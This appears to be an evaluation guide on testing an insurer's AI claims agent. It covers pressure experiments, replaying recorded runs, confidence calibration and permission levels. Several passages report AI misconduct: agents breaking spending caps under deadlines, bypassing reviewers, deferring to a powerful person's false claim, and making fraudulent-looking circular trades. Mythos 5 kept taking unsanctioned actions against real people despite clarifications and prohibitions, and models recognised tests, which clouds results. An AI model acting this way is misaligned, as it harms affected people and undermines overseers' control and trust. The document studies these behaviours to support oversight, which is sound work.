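Each model had only six runs, three at each level of pressure. Five of the ten models exceeded the cap in all six, and pressure can't raise a violation rate that is already 100%. The insurer should therefore choose cases that its agent usually gets right but could get wrong under pressure. The performance-pressure condition in EAIR also combined several pressures, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered.

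In another workflow, the agents chose who should review a contract. In 23 of 30 baseline runs, they bypassed the reviewer who had the necessary policy. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure most improved both the choice of reviewer and the detection of the contract's main problem.

Ma and colleagues also show how to separate the pressure of a person's job title from that of their power over the agent. In a third workflow, an agent investigates an incident while someone wrongly blames a vendor. The agent publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the person making the claim was an intern, and in 20% when it was a vice president with power over the agent. Either the title or the power could explain the difference, so the researchers varied them separately in 48 more runs.

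| | Wrong cause published, with power | Wrong cause published, without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | 6 of 12 runs | 3 of 12 |
| Engineer | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Power added 25 percentage points to the error rate, while the more senior title didn't increase it. But the sample is small. The 48 runs form 24 pairs that differ only in whether the person has power. In 16 pairs, power made no difference. In 7 pairs, the agent was wrong only when the person had power, and in 1 pair it was wrong only when the person didn't. If power had no effect, each of these 8 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would be:

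2 × (1 + 8) / 2^8 = 0.07

This calculation is McNemar's exact test. A result of 7% is suggestive, but it misses the usual 5% threshold.

### Replaying one decision

A pressure may matter only at one point in a long run, such as just after a referral fails. Running the whole case many times to study that point takes a lot of compute. The evaluator can instead cut a recorded run just before the decision and change something in the history, as in *AURA-Eval*, then let the agent continue from there many times.

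The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, used this method after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity skills test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replay. On long tasks, the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key action and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person affected was real and had no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the tools' responses. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225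 per model.

Mythos 5 continued the unsanctioned conduct in all 25 replays that had the full 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to, it continued in 3 of 25, or 12% (95% interval 4% to 30%). This added prohibition is the cleanest test of a single change, because the clarifications changed several facts at once. The study varied the model's information but not the pressure on it. The insurer could use the same method to add a deadline.

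The researchers also used the same summaries to ask Mythos 5 directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope, but its conduct in the replays didn't change.

Replay rates depend on where the replay starts, and a replay starts from a situation that many ordinary runs never reach. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the conduct in 83% of runs in Anthropic's separate replay, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), however, reports unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 9 of 43 runs (21%) in the original test.

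To estimate the overall risk, the insurer has to multiply the overpayment rate in the replays by the share of claims that reach the point where the replays start. In an invented example, if the agent overpays in 40% of replays that start after a second failed referral, and 5% of claims reach that point, this route would lead to overpayment on 2% of claims.

### Is the increase real?

Suppose the insurer runs 30 cases 10 times each in the neutral version and 10 times each with a strong deadline. The agent breaks its spending limit in 18 of 300 neutral runs (6%) and 42 of 300 deadline runs (14%), an invented increase of 8 percentage points. If all 600 runs were independent, the standard error would be:

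√(0.06 × 0.94/300 + 0.14 × 0.86/300) = 2.4 points

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3 to 13 points, so the increase looks real.

But the 10 runs of each case aren't independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error increases to 4.7 points and the interval becomes about −1 to 17, so the insurer could no longer rule out that the deadline had no effect.

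This second interval treats the two versions as if they used different claims. Because they use the same ones, the insurer can subtract each case's neutral violation rate from its rate under the deadline, which cancels out most of the variation between claims, and then average the 30 differences. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average is:

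15 / √30 = 2.7 points

For 30 differences, the interval extends about 2.05 standard errors either way, which gives an increase of 2 to 14 points. Each case's rate already includes its repeated runs, so this interval needs no further correction for clustering. If several cases come from the same dispute, the insurer should average those cases first.

Comparing within cases helps less when the pressure affects only a few of them. Suppose three cases go from 1 violation in 10 runs to 9 in 10, and the other 27 don't change. Total violations still increase from 18 to 42, but the differences vary so much from case to case that the interval is again about −1 to 17. The insurer can't say how often deadlines will matter across all its claims, because that depends on how common those three kinds of claim are. It can still be confident that deadlines matter in the three cases, so it should report the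 difference for each case as well as the average.

Testing several pressures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the insurer runs five independent tests at the 5% threshold and none of the pressures has any effect, it still has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of finding at least one "effect". To reduce that chance, it can choose one main comparison in advance or use a 1% threshold for each pressure.

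### Permission, realism and recognizing the test

Even a clear increase may mean that the agent took the wording as permission, rather than that it gave in to pressure. Sugiura and colleagues told the roasters that revenue was the only metric that mattered and that the method was entirely their decision, which an agent could reasonably read as permission for circular trades. When the researchers added one sentence, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, trades at inflated prices disappeared and the agents turned to legitimate methods, such as selling below cost.

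The insurer can check for this by showing each pressure version to claims handlers and asking what the agent is now allowed to do. If a manager with authority over spending limits writes "do whatever it takes to pay her today", some handlers may say the limit no longer applies. That version changes what the agent should do, so it doesn't belong in the test. The insurer can also run every version with an extra sentence restating the limit. If the violations stop, the insurer should add that sentence to the agent's real instructions. If they continue, the agent is breaking a clear rule under pressure.

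The influence of an artificial scenario is harder to rule out. Jiang and Tang say their results are a lower bound because a simulation lacks real stakes. But the results could also overstate the effect of pressure if an agent takes more care with real money than with an obviously invented emergency. The insurer can insert deadlines and complaints from real emails into recorded claims, then ask handlers to pick out the altered files. If they succeed much more often than chance, the scenarios aren't realistic enough.

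The agent may also recognize that it is in a test, which can bias the results in either direction. It may break rules it would otherwise keep if it thinks the money and the customer are imaginary, or behave better than usual if it realizes the test is about its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of both beliefs when they gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra attempted the most serious unsanctioned step in 32% of runs, but it might have acted differently if it had believed the results were real.

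Mythos 5 attempted that step in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these models had improved or just recognized the test.

An agent's claim that a situation is simulated doesn't excuse a violation, because the claim may be false. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic showed simulation awareness, even though the work was real. They recommend that evaluators treat a model's bad conduct as important evidence even when its output describes the situation as simulated.

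To measure how often the agent recognizes a test, the insurer can search its reasoning for signs of suspicion, then ask an open question about the task's purpose after the run ends. Asking earlier could make the agent suspect a test. The two methods can give very different results. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose 45% of the time.

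The most important check in a pressure experiment is whether one version makes the agent suspect a test more often than the other. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 5% of neutral runs and 30% of deadline runs, and never breaks the limit when it does. If the observed violation rates are 6% and 14%, the rates among runs where it doesn't suspect a test are 6.3% (6/0.95) and 20% (14/0.70). If the agent would have broken the limit at those same rates in the other runs had it not suspected a test, the deadline's true effect is about 14 percentage points instead of 8. The insurer can't be sure of that assumption, so it should rewrite the deadline version until the agent suspects a test about equally often in both versions, then repeat the comparison.

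## Finding judgments that are wrong but confident

The insurer's staff can't check every decision, so they would like to review only those the agent is unsure about. Nobody would then review a decision that is wrong but confident. A confident error is a decision outside the acceptable set that the agent made with confidence above a threshold fixed in advance. To count these errors, the evaluators need a confidence figure for every run.

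### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does this in a separate request after the model has answered. The request calls for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct and 100 means total certainty. The evaluator can also ask the model earlier, ask someone else, or compare repeated runs.

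| Method | Extra work per decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before the task | One short request | The agent hasn't yet met the difficulties |
| Ask during the task | One figure per step | The question can change what the agent does next |
| Ask after the task | One request | The agent is judging its own work |
| Ask a separate reviewer | One request that includes the whole run | A reviewer built on a related model may share the agent's mistakes |
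| Measure agreement between runs | Several complete runs | It can't detect a mistake that every run makes |

When the agent states its confidence at every step, the evaluator has to reduce those figures to one for the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared the last figure, the lowest and the average. For a standard agent in a simulated household, the lowest figure came closest to the actual success rate, perhaps because one bad step can ruin a run. The researchers also kept the agent's stated doubts in its memory to influence its later steps. An evaluator who only wants to measure confidence should therefore ask for the figure in a copy of the run.

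The insurer can also measure confidence by the agreement between runs, without asking the agent how confident it is. The claims agent paid in 11 of its 20 runs on the doctor's note, asked for a letter in 5 and denied the claim in 4, so these decisions would get confidences of 55%, 25% and 20%. The insurer should calculate these percentages from the decisions recorded in its database, not from the agent's closing messages.

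### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be evaluated on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones.

To measure calibration, evaluators usually sort the decisions into ten bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculate the expected calibration error:

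ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total number of decisions, and the other two terms are the bin's share of good decisions and its average confidence. A score of 0 is best.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one:

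AUROC = (pairs where the good decision has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one good and one bad decision

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. If c_i is the confidence in decision i, and y_i is 1 for a good decision and 0 for a bad one, then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. The following table compares two invented agents that each make 80 good decisions out of 100.

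| | Always says 80% | Says 99% when right, 91% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Bad decisions found by reviewing the 20 least confident | 4 on average | 20 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every decision, so the staff might as well choose which ones to review at random. No correction to its figures would change this. The second agent is badly overconfident, but the staff could find every mistake by reviewing all decisions below 95%. They could also correct its figures by treating 91% as a warning.

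The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a decomposition from weather forecasting that explains why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far the success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. The first agent scores 0 − 0 + 0.16. The second scores about 0.17 − 0.16 + 0.16, so its excellent resolution almost offsets its poor reliability. The insurer should report calibration and AUROC alongside the Brier score.

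Sorting decisions into bins can also hide some of the calibration error. The second agent's two confidence levels both fall in the top bin, where their errors partly cancel. Treating the levels separately raises the agent's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.19. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that binning tends to underestimate calibration error.

A risk-coverage curve is closer to the insurer's actual choice. The evaluator sorts the decisions from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top share κ, for every value of κ:

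risk(κ) = bad decisions among the κN most confident / κN

The agent that always says 80% has a risk of about 20% at every level of coverage. The other agent's risk is 0 up to 80% coverage, then rises to 20%. The insurer can see how many claims the agent could settle without review at a given error rate.

Real systems can also improve in calibration without improving much in discrimination. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), a separate estimator uses 48 features calculated from the token probabilities across a whole run to predict whether the run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, the agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.61. The better version of the estimator reduced the error to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only to 0.64, because it had mostly learned that the agents usually failed. Rabanser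 and colleagues likewise found that newer models had improved in calibration but not in discrimination.

No source of confidence works everywhere. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, three of them in customer service. Averaged over the models and tasks, the AUROC was 0.71 for agreement between the sets of actions in different runs, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages are optimistic because they use the best variant of each method in each setting. On the airline tasks, one form of self-assessment scored as low as 0.23 for one model, so its confidence was usually higher when it failed. Results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the steps were combined. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging a score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only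 the first step gave 0.23. The insurer therefore has to check any method on its own claims.

### Counting confident errors

Suppose the insurer sets the threshold at 80% and runs 40 cases 10 times each. In these 400 invented runs, the agent is confident in 240, and 36 of those end in an unacceptable decision. The confident-error rate has two forms:

share of all runs = 36 / 400 = 9%

share of confident runs = 36 / 240 = 15%

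The first rate is how often a customer would get a bad decision that nobody reviews. The second is how often a confident decision is bad, which a supervisor needs to know before trusting one. One rate can fall while the other rises. If a new version is confident in only 100 runs and 20 of those are bad, the first rate falls to 5% and the second rises to 20%.

The evaluators can also compare the count of bad decisions with the agent's confidence. If the agent's confidence averaged 90% across the 240 runs, a calibrated agent would have made about 24 bad decisions in them. If 60 of all 400 runs were bad, reviewing only the 160 less confident runs would catch 24 of them and miss the 36 among the confident runs.

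Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 11% to 20% for the second rate. Resampling whole cases would probably give a wider interval.

### Scattered and stable errors

The total of 36 errors doesn't show whether the agent makes occasional mistakes on many cases or consistent mistakes on a few. Suppose 20 of the errors come from two cases that the agent confidently gets wrong in all ten runs, and the other 16 are spread over 12 cases, with one or two in each. Rerunning one of those 12 cases would usually produce a good decision, but rerunning either of the first two would not.

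Majority voting helps only with scattered errors. If each run makes a good decision independently with probability p, the chance that at least three of five runs do so is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Taking the majority vote of five runs raises a 60% chance of a good decision to 68% and a 90% chance to 99%. But it lowers a 10% chance to 0.9%, because voting selects the agent's usual decision, which in this case is wrong. If the agent is always wrong, all five runs agree, just as they would if it were always right, so comparing runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent always makes.

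Confident mistakes can make up most of a good model's errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then varied each one in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options. They scored the consistency of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong 6% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest, so consistent answers were more likely to be right. But most answers were consistent, and that group contained 60% of all the wrong ones. In 77.7% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The study counted each kind of variation separately, so one repeated mistake could count up to ten times in each test setup.

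Checking answers against a second model catches only some confident errors. On 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models failed independently.

Results from older models show how misleading high agreement can be. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from the GPT-4.1 family. For 77% of the difficult science question sets it answered, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

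Reasoning before answering may make the remaining errors more stable across repeated runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the same model with reasoning on and off, on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on graduate science questions, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning still helped overall, because the share of questions that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%.

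To find stable errors, the insurer needs a standard from outside the agent, such as the acceptable sets its panel agreed on. It should reserve part of its reviewing time for decisions where the runs were unanimous and confident. If handlers check 60 such decisions on unrelated claims and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### Overconfidence in coding agents

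In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict their own success. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automatic tests checked whether each repair worked.

A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. Afterwards, it saw the finished repair. In a final condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the repair before giving its estimate.

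| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the run | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| With the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| With the finished repair, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models' estimates of their chance of success were far higher than their actual success rates, both before and after the repairs. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

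Confidence fell during the work by similar amounts on successes and failures, so the drop does not by itself show growing insight. By 75% of the way through the run, Claude's average estimate was below its actual success rate, and its AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was an exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

Seeing the finished repair didn't help the models tell good repairs from bad ones, as the AUROC figures show.

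| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| With the finished repair | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| With the finished repair, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates made beforehand were slightly better for all three models, though the differences are within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that seeing a plausible repair makes the reviewer more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The reviewer first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing the repair, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

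Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for every model and reduced the share of failed repairs rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. One of the failed repairs was a one-line change for a library website. The ordinary reviewer thought the change was sensible and gave it 85%, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave it 25%. Looking for bugs raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

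For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence almost equally on good repairs (11 points) and bad ones (12 points). Applying a simple formula to the ordinary estimates calibrated them much better, with an error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. The instruction lowered Gemini's and Claude's confidence more on bad repairs than on good ones. If this difference holds up, the instruction makes their confidence better at separating good repairs from bad, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm it.

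The insurer could ask a reviewer to find the strongest reason a handler would reject each decision. It should then check whether the reviewer's confidence drops more on unacceptable decisions than on acceptable ones. If it drops equally on both, the reviewer has become less confident overall without getting better at telling them apart.

Other models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of succeeding at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. All of them overestimated their chances, GLM-5.2 by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

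### How the question changes the answer

A confidence figure also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. Depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, the average was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

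Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration. But the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The insurer could still try presenting the agent's decision as a colleague's, provided it also checks whether this changes how well the agent's confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones.

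Smaller changes to the wording or scale of the confidence question also affect the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the question, with different scales and with words such as "certainty" in place of "probability". Stated confidence varied more with these changes than with changes to the original prompt. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models' answers cluster on round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than the usual 0 to 100. If the claims agent often answers exactly 80 because of this clustering, changing the threshold from "above 80" to "at least 80" could reclassify a large share of the runs.

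Another option is to ask the agent about something other than its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-report across 12 models and 38 tasks, and found that reports of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. More elaborate questions don't always help, though. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking for weights on several estimates increased errors by 2 to 4 points. The models in that study were judging the probability of events, so the effect on an agent's confidence in its own work may differ.

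The insurer should choose the question's wording, scale and timing before the test and keep them the same for every version of the agent. It can also ask a second version of the question on some of the runs. If the confident-error rate differs a lot between the two versions, the rate depends partly on how the question is asked.

### Training an agent to predict failure

Developers can also train an agent to give better figures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state at every step of a simulated household task how likely it was to succeed in the end. Part of the training reward was:

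1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when c equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions of the training, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have had a calibration error near 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

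Training did make the agents better at telling successful attempts from failed ones early in the task. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with 20% for all attempts. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to remove differences in difficulty. Here training made no clear difference, though in a second simulated environment it helped during the first few steps. The agents had learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but mostly could not predict which attempts at a given task would fail.

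The insurer can make the same comparison by calculating AUROC only from pairs of runs of the same case. An agent that scores well overall and 0.5 within cases can help staff pick out difficult claims, but it can't warn them about a bad run on a claim it usually handles well.

### Confidence without a correct answer

So far, each decision has counted as either good or bad. On a disputed claim, the meaning of 60% confidence is less obvious. Suppose that for each claim in a group, 60% of handlers would ask for a letter, and the evaluators treat the majority's choice as correct. An agent that always asks and reports 60% confidence is scored as correct every time, so its calibration error is 0.4, even though its 60% exactly matches the share of handlers who would ask. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2022 argument against using standard calibration measures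 when human labellers disagree.

The evaluators can instead ask for a forecast about the panel. One possibility is the chance that a randomly chosen handler would accept the decision. If the agent forecasts q and a share a of the handlers accept the decision, its average Brier score over their votes is:

(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

In the invented panel, 7 of 10 handlers would accept payment. A forecast of 70% gets the best possible score, 0.21, which comes entirely from the handlers' disagreement. A forecast of 95% scores 0.27. The question has to be specific, because an agent could reasonably answer 95% if asked whether a majority of the panel would accept payment.

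The evaluators can also ask how the panel's first choices would split. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, gives a Brier score for comparing such a forecast with one person's choice:

(1/K) Σ_d (o_d − p_d)²

K is the number of possible decisions, p_d is the forecast for decision d, and o_d is 1 if the person chose d and 0 otherwise. The log score is −ln(p_d) for the decision the person chose. The table shows both scores averaged over the panel's ten votes (6 to ask, 3 to pay and 1 to deny), along with the forecast's total variation distance from the actual split. Lower is better on all three.

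| Forecast: ask, pay, deny | Distance | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| One-third each | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.40 | 0.27 | Infinite |

The log score gives an agent an infinite penalty if it forecasts a 0% chance of a decision that someone then makes. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum forecast, such as 1%. With small panels, the Brier and log scores are fairer than the distance because they reward a forecast of how handlers in general would split, even when the ten handlers on a panel happen to vote differently.

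In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used all three measures to compare models' forecasts with five people's ratings of the severity of online comments. In one example, where the people split two to three, a baseline model put most of its weight on one rating. A model trained on the full spread of ratings followed the split more closely and did better overall on every measure.

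The insurer shouldn't assume that a model's stated confidence reflects this kind of disagreement. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with how much five people disagreed about the politeness of each of 498 requests. The correlation was between −0.14 and 0.14 for every model. The evaluators therefore have to ask about the expected split separately.

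### Disputed matters presented as settled

An agent can make an acceptable decision and still mislead the insurer by presenting it as the only possible one. To detect this, the evaluators can choose cases where no decision won more than 70% of the panel's votes and flag every run in which the agent forecasts at least 90% for one decision. They also need control cases where the panel was nearly unanimous, because an agent that called every case disputed would never trigger a flag.

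Suppose the agent gives such one-sided forecasts in 120 of 200 runs on disputed cases and in 190 of 200 runs on controls. It correctly treats the controls as settled in 95% of runs, but it also treats the disputed cases as settled in 60%. Those 120 runs belong in a separate count from the confident errors, because the agent's decisions in them may all be acceptable.

Evaluators should also check the agent's written explanation. A person or a validated model grader can search the internal notes on disputed cases for statements such as "the policy clearly requires a denial". The letter to the customer can still state the decision plainly. If the agent forecasts a split of 60%, 30% and 10% but writes that the policy is clear, the insurer can try telling it to record the forecast in its notes.

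## Using the results to decide what the agent may do alone

After these tests, the insurer knows, for each kind of claim, how often the agent's decisions were acceptable, how often two runs agreed, how many referrals the agent missed and how often it was confidently wrong. The insurer now has to turn those results into permissions, and four are enough for the claims agent.

| Permission | What the agent does | What people do |
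|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reads the file and recommends a decision | Decide the claim and carry out every step |
| Prepare for approval | Fills in the payment or drafts the letter | Check it, then release or reject it |
| Act within limits | Pays or writes to the customer itself, up to a fixed amount and only for listed kinds of claim | Handle everything outside the limits and check a sample |
| Act alone | Decides every claim of that kind | Set the policy and handle complaints |

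Different actions on the same claim can have different permissions. On a disputed claim, the agent could ask for a fuller letter without approval, since a needless request delays the claim by a few days, while a supervisor still releases every payment. The agent's tools should match its permissions, so an agent that only advises shouldn't have a working payment tool. The Singapore Consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) includes least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, among its ten principles for managing agents.

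### Capability and permission

A new claims handler may be able to value a $50,000 claim but still need a manager's signature to pay it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate each system separately for what it can do, from C1 to C5, and what it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5.

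At A1, the agent performs single tasks when a person calls it. At A2, it recommends and people act. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. At A4, people set the goal and the constraints but don't approve individual steps, and at A5 they only set policy. The system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system.

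Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that each run one level below the highest level they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but is limited to A3, because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data that depends on it. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be replaced once it is down a well.

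Zheng and colleagues also summarize a 2025 scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This scale is useful for planning how much staff time an agent will need, but they object that it has no procedure for choosing a level. An agent that waits for approval before every action is at level 1 on the user-role scale but can be at level 3 on ExxonMobil's. At level 4 on the user-role scale, the user is called an "approver" but gets involved only when the consequences are high. An insurer that wrote "level 4, with human approval" into its policy could authorize far more than it intended, so it should describe each permission in words.

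ExxonMobil's scale gives little information about how often an agent fails. Its capability levels describe kinds of ability, such as planning or using several tools, and it relies on the company's existing questionnaires to judge acceptable risk. Two agents at C4 could have very different rates of confident error, which the insurer's repeated runs measure.

### Setting the release gates

A release gate is a test result that an agent must reach before it gets a task or more autonomy. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe evaluation results as the basis for approving an agent, widening its scope, giving it more autonomy or rolling it back. They therefore treat the thresholds and grading rules as evidence that auditors should be able to inspect.

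The insurer should write its gates before the test, because people who have already seen an error rate of 2.3% will find good reasons for a limit of 2.5%. The document should state which cases the agent will face, how many runs it will get and what happens if it fails. It should also set a separate limit for each of these:

- forbidden actions, such as revealing a diagnosis
- confident errors, as a share of all runs
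- consistency, measured by how often two runs of a case reach the same decision
- missed escalations, as a share of the claims that needed a person

The agent has to meet all four, because an average would let a good result on one measure make up for a dangerous result on another. Averaging over different kinds of claim is just as misleading. Suppose 90% of claims are routine and the agent handles 99.5% of them acceptably, but it manages only 70% of the disputed ones. Its average of 96.6% would pass a 95% threshold, and it would be allowed to decide disputed claims alone despite getting 30% of them wrong. For this reason, *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether company agents are ready to use, scores 12 dimensions separately. A useful agent can still be unfit for release if it is weak on a high-risk dimension, and reviewers can restrict it instead of rejecting it.

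The insurer should compare each limit with the unfavourable end of the interval, which is the upper end for error rates and the lower end for consistency. Suppose the limit for confident errors is 2%, and the agent makes 2 in 300 independent runs. The observed rate is 0.7%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.1%, so the agent fails.

This rule often rejects good agents when the test is small. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass that 300-run test only about 20% of the time, but would pass a test with 2,000 independent runs about 98% of the time. This gives the people who want the release a reason to pay for a bigger test. A gate based on the observed rate would instead leave customers to bear the uncertainty.

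Repeated retesting can let an agent pass a gate by luck. An agent that makes a severe error in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of making none in 300 runs. If its developers get five attempts, and their changes between attempts don't lower the error rate, the chance that at least one attempt has no severe errors rises to 22%. The insurer should record every attempt and use new private cases for each one.

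Some exceptions are reasonable, such as when the agent narrowly misses the consistency limit because of a rule that the insurer has since rewritten. The insurer should specify in the gate who may grant them. That person shouldn't be responsible for the launch date, and should give a written reason and an expiry date for each exception. The insurer should allow no exceptions for forbidden actions and should lower the agent's permission instead.

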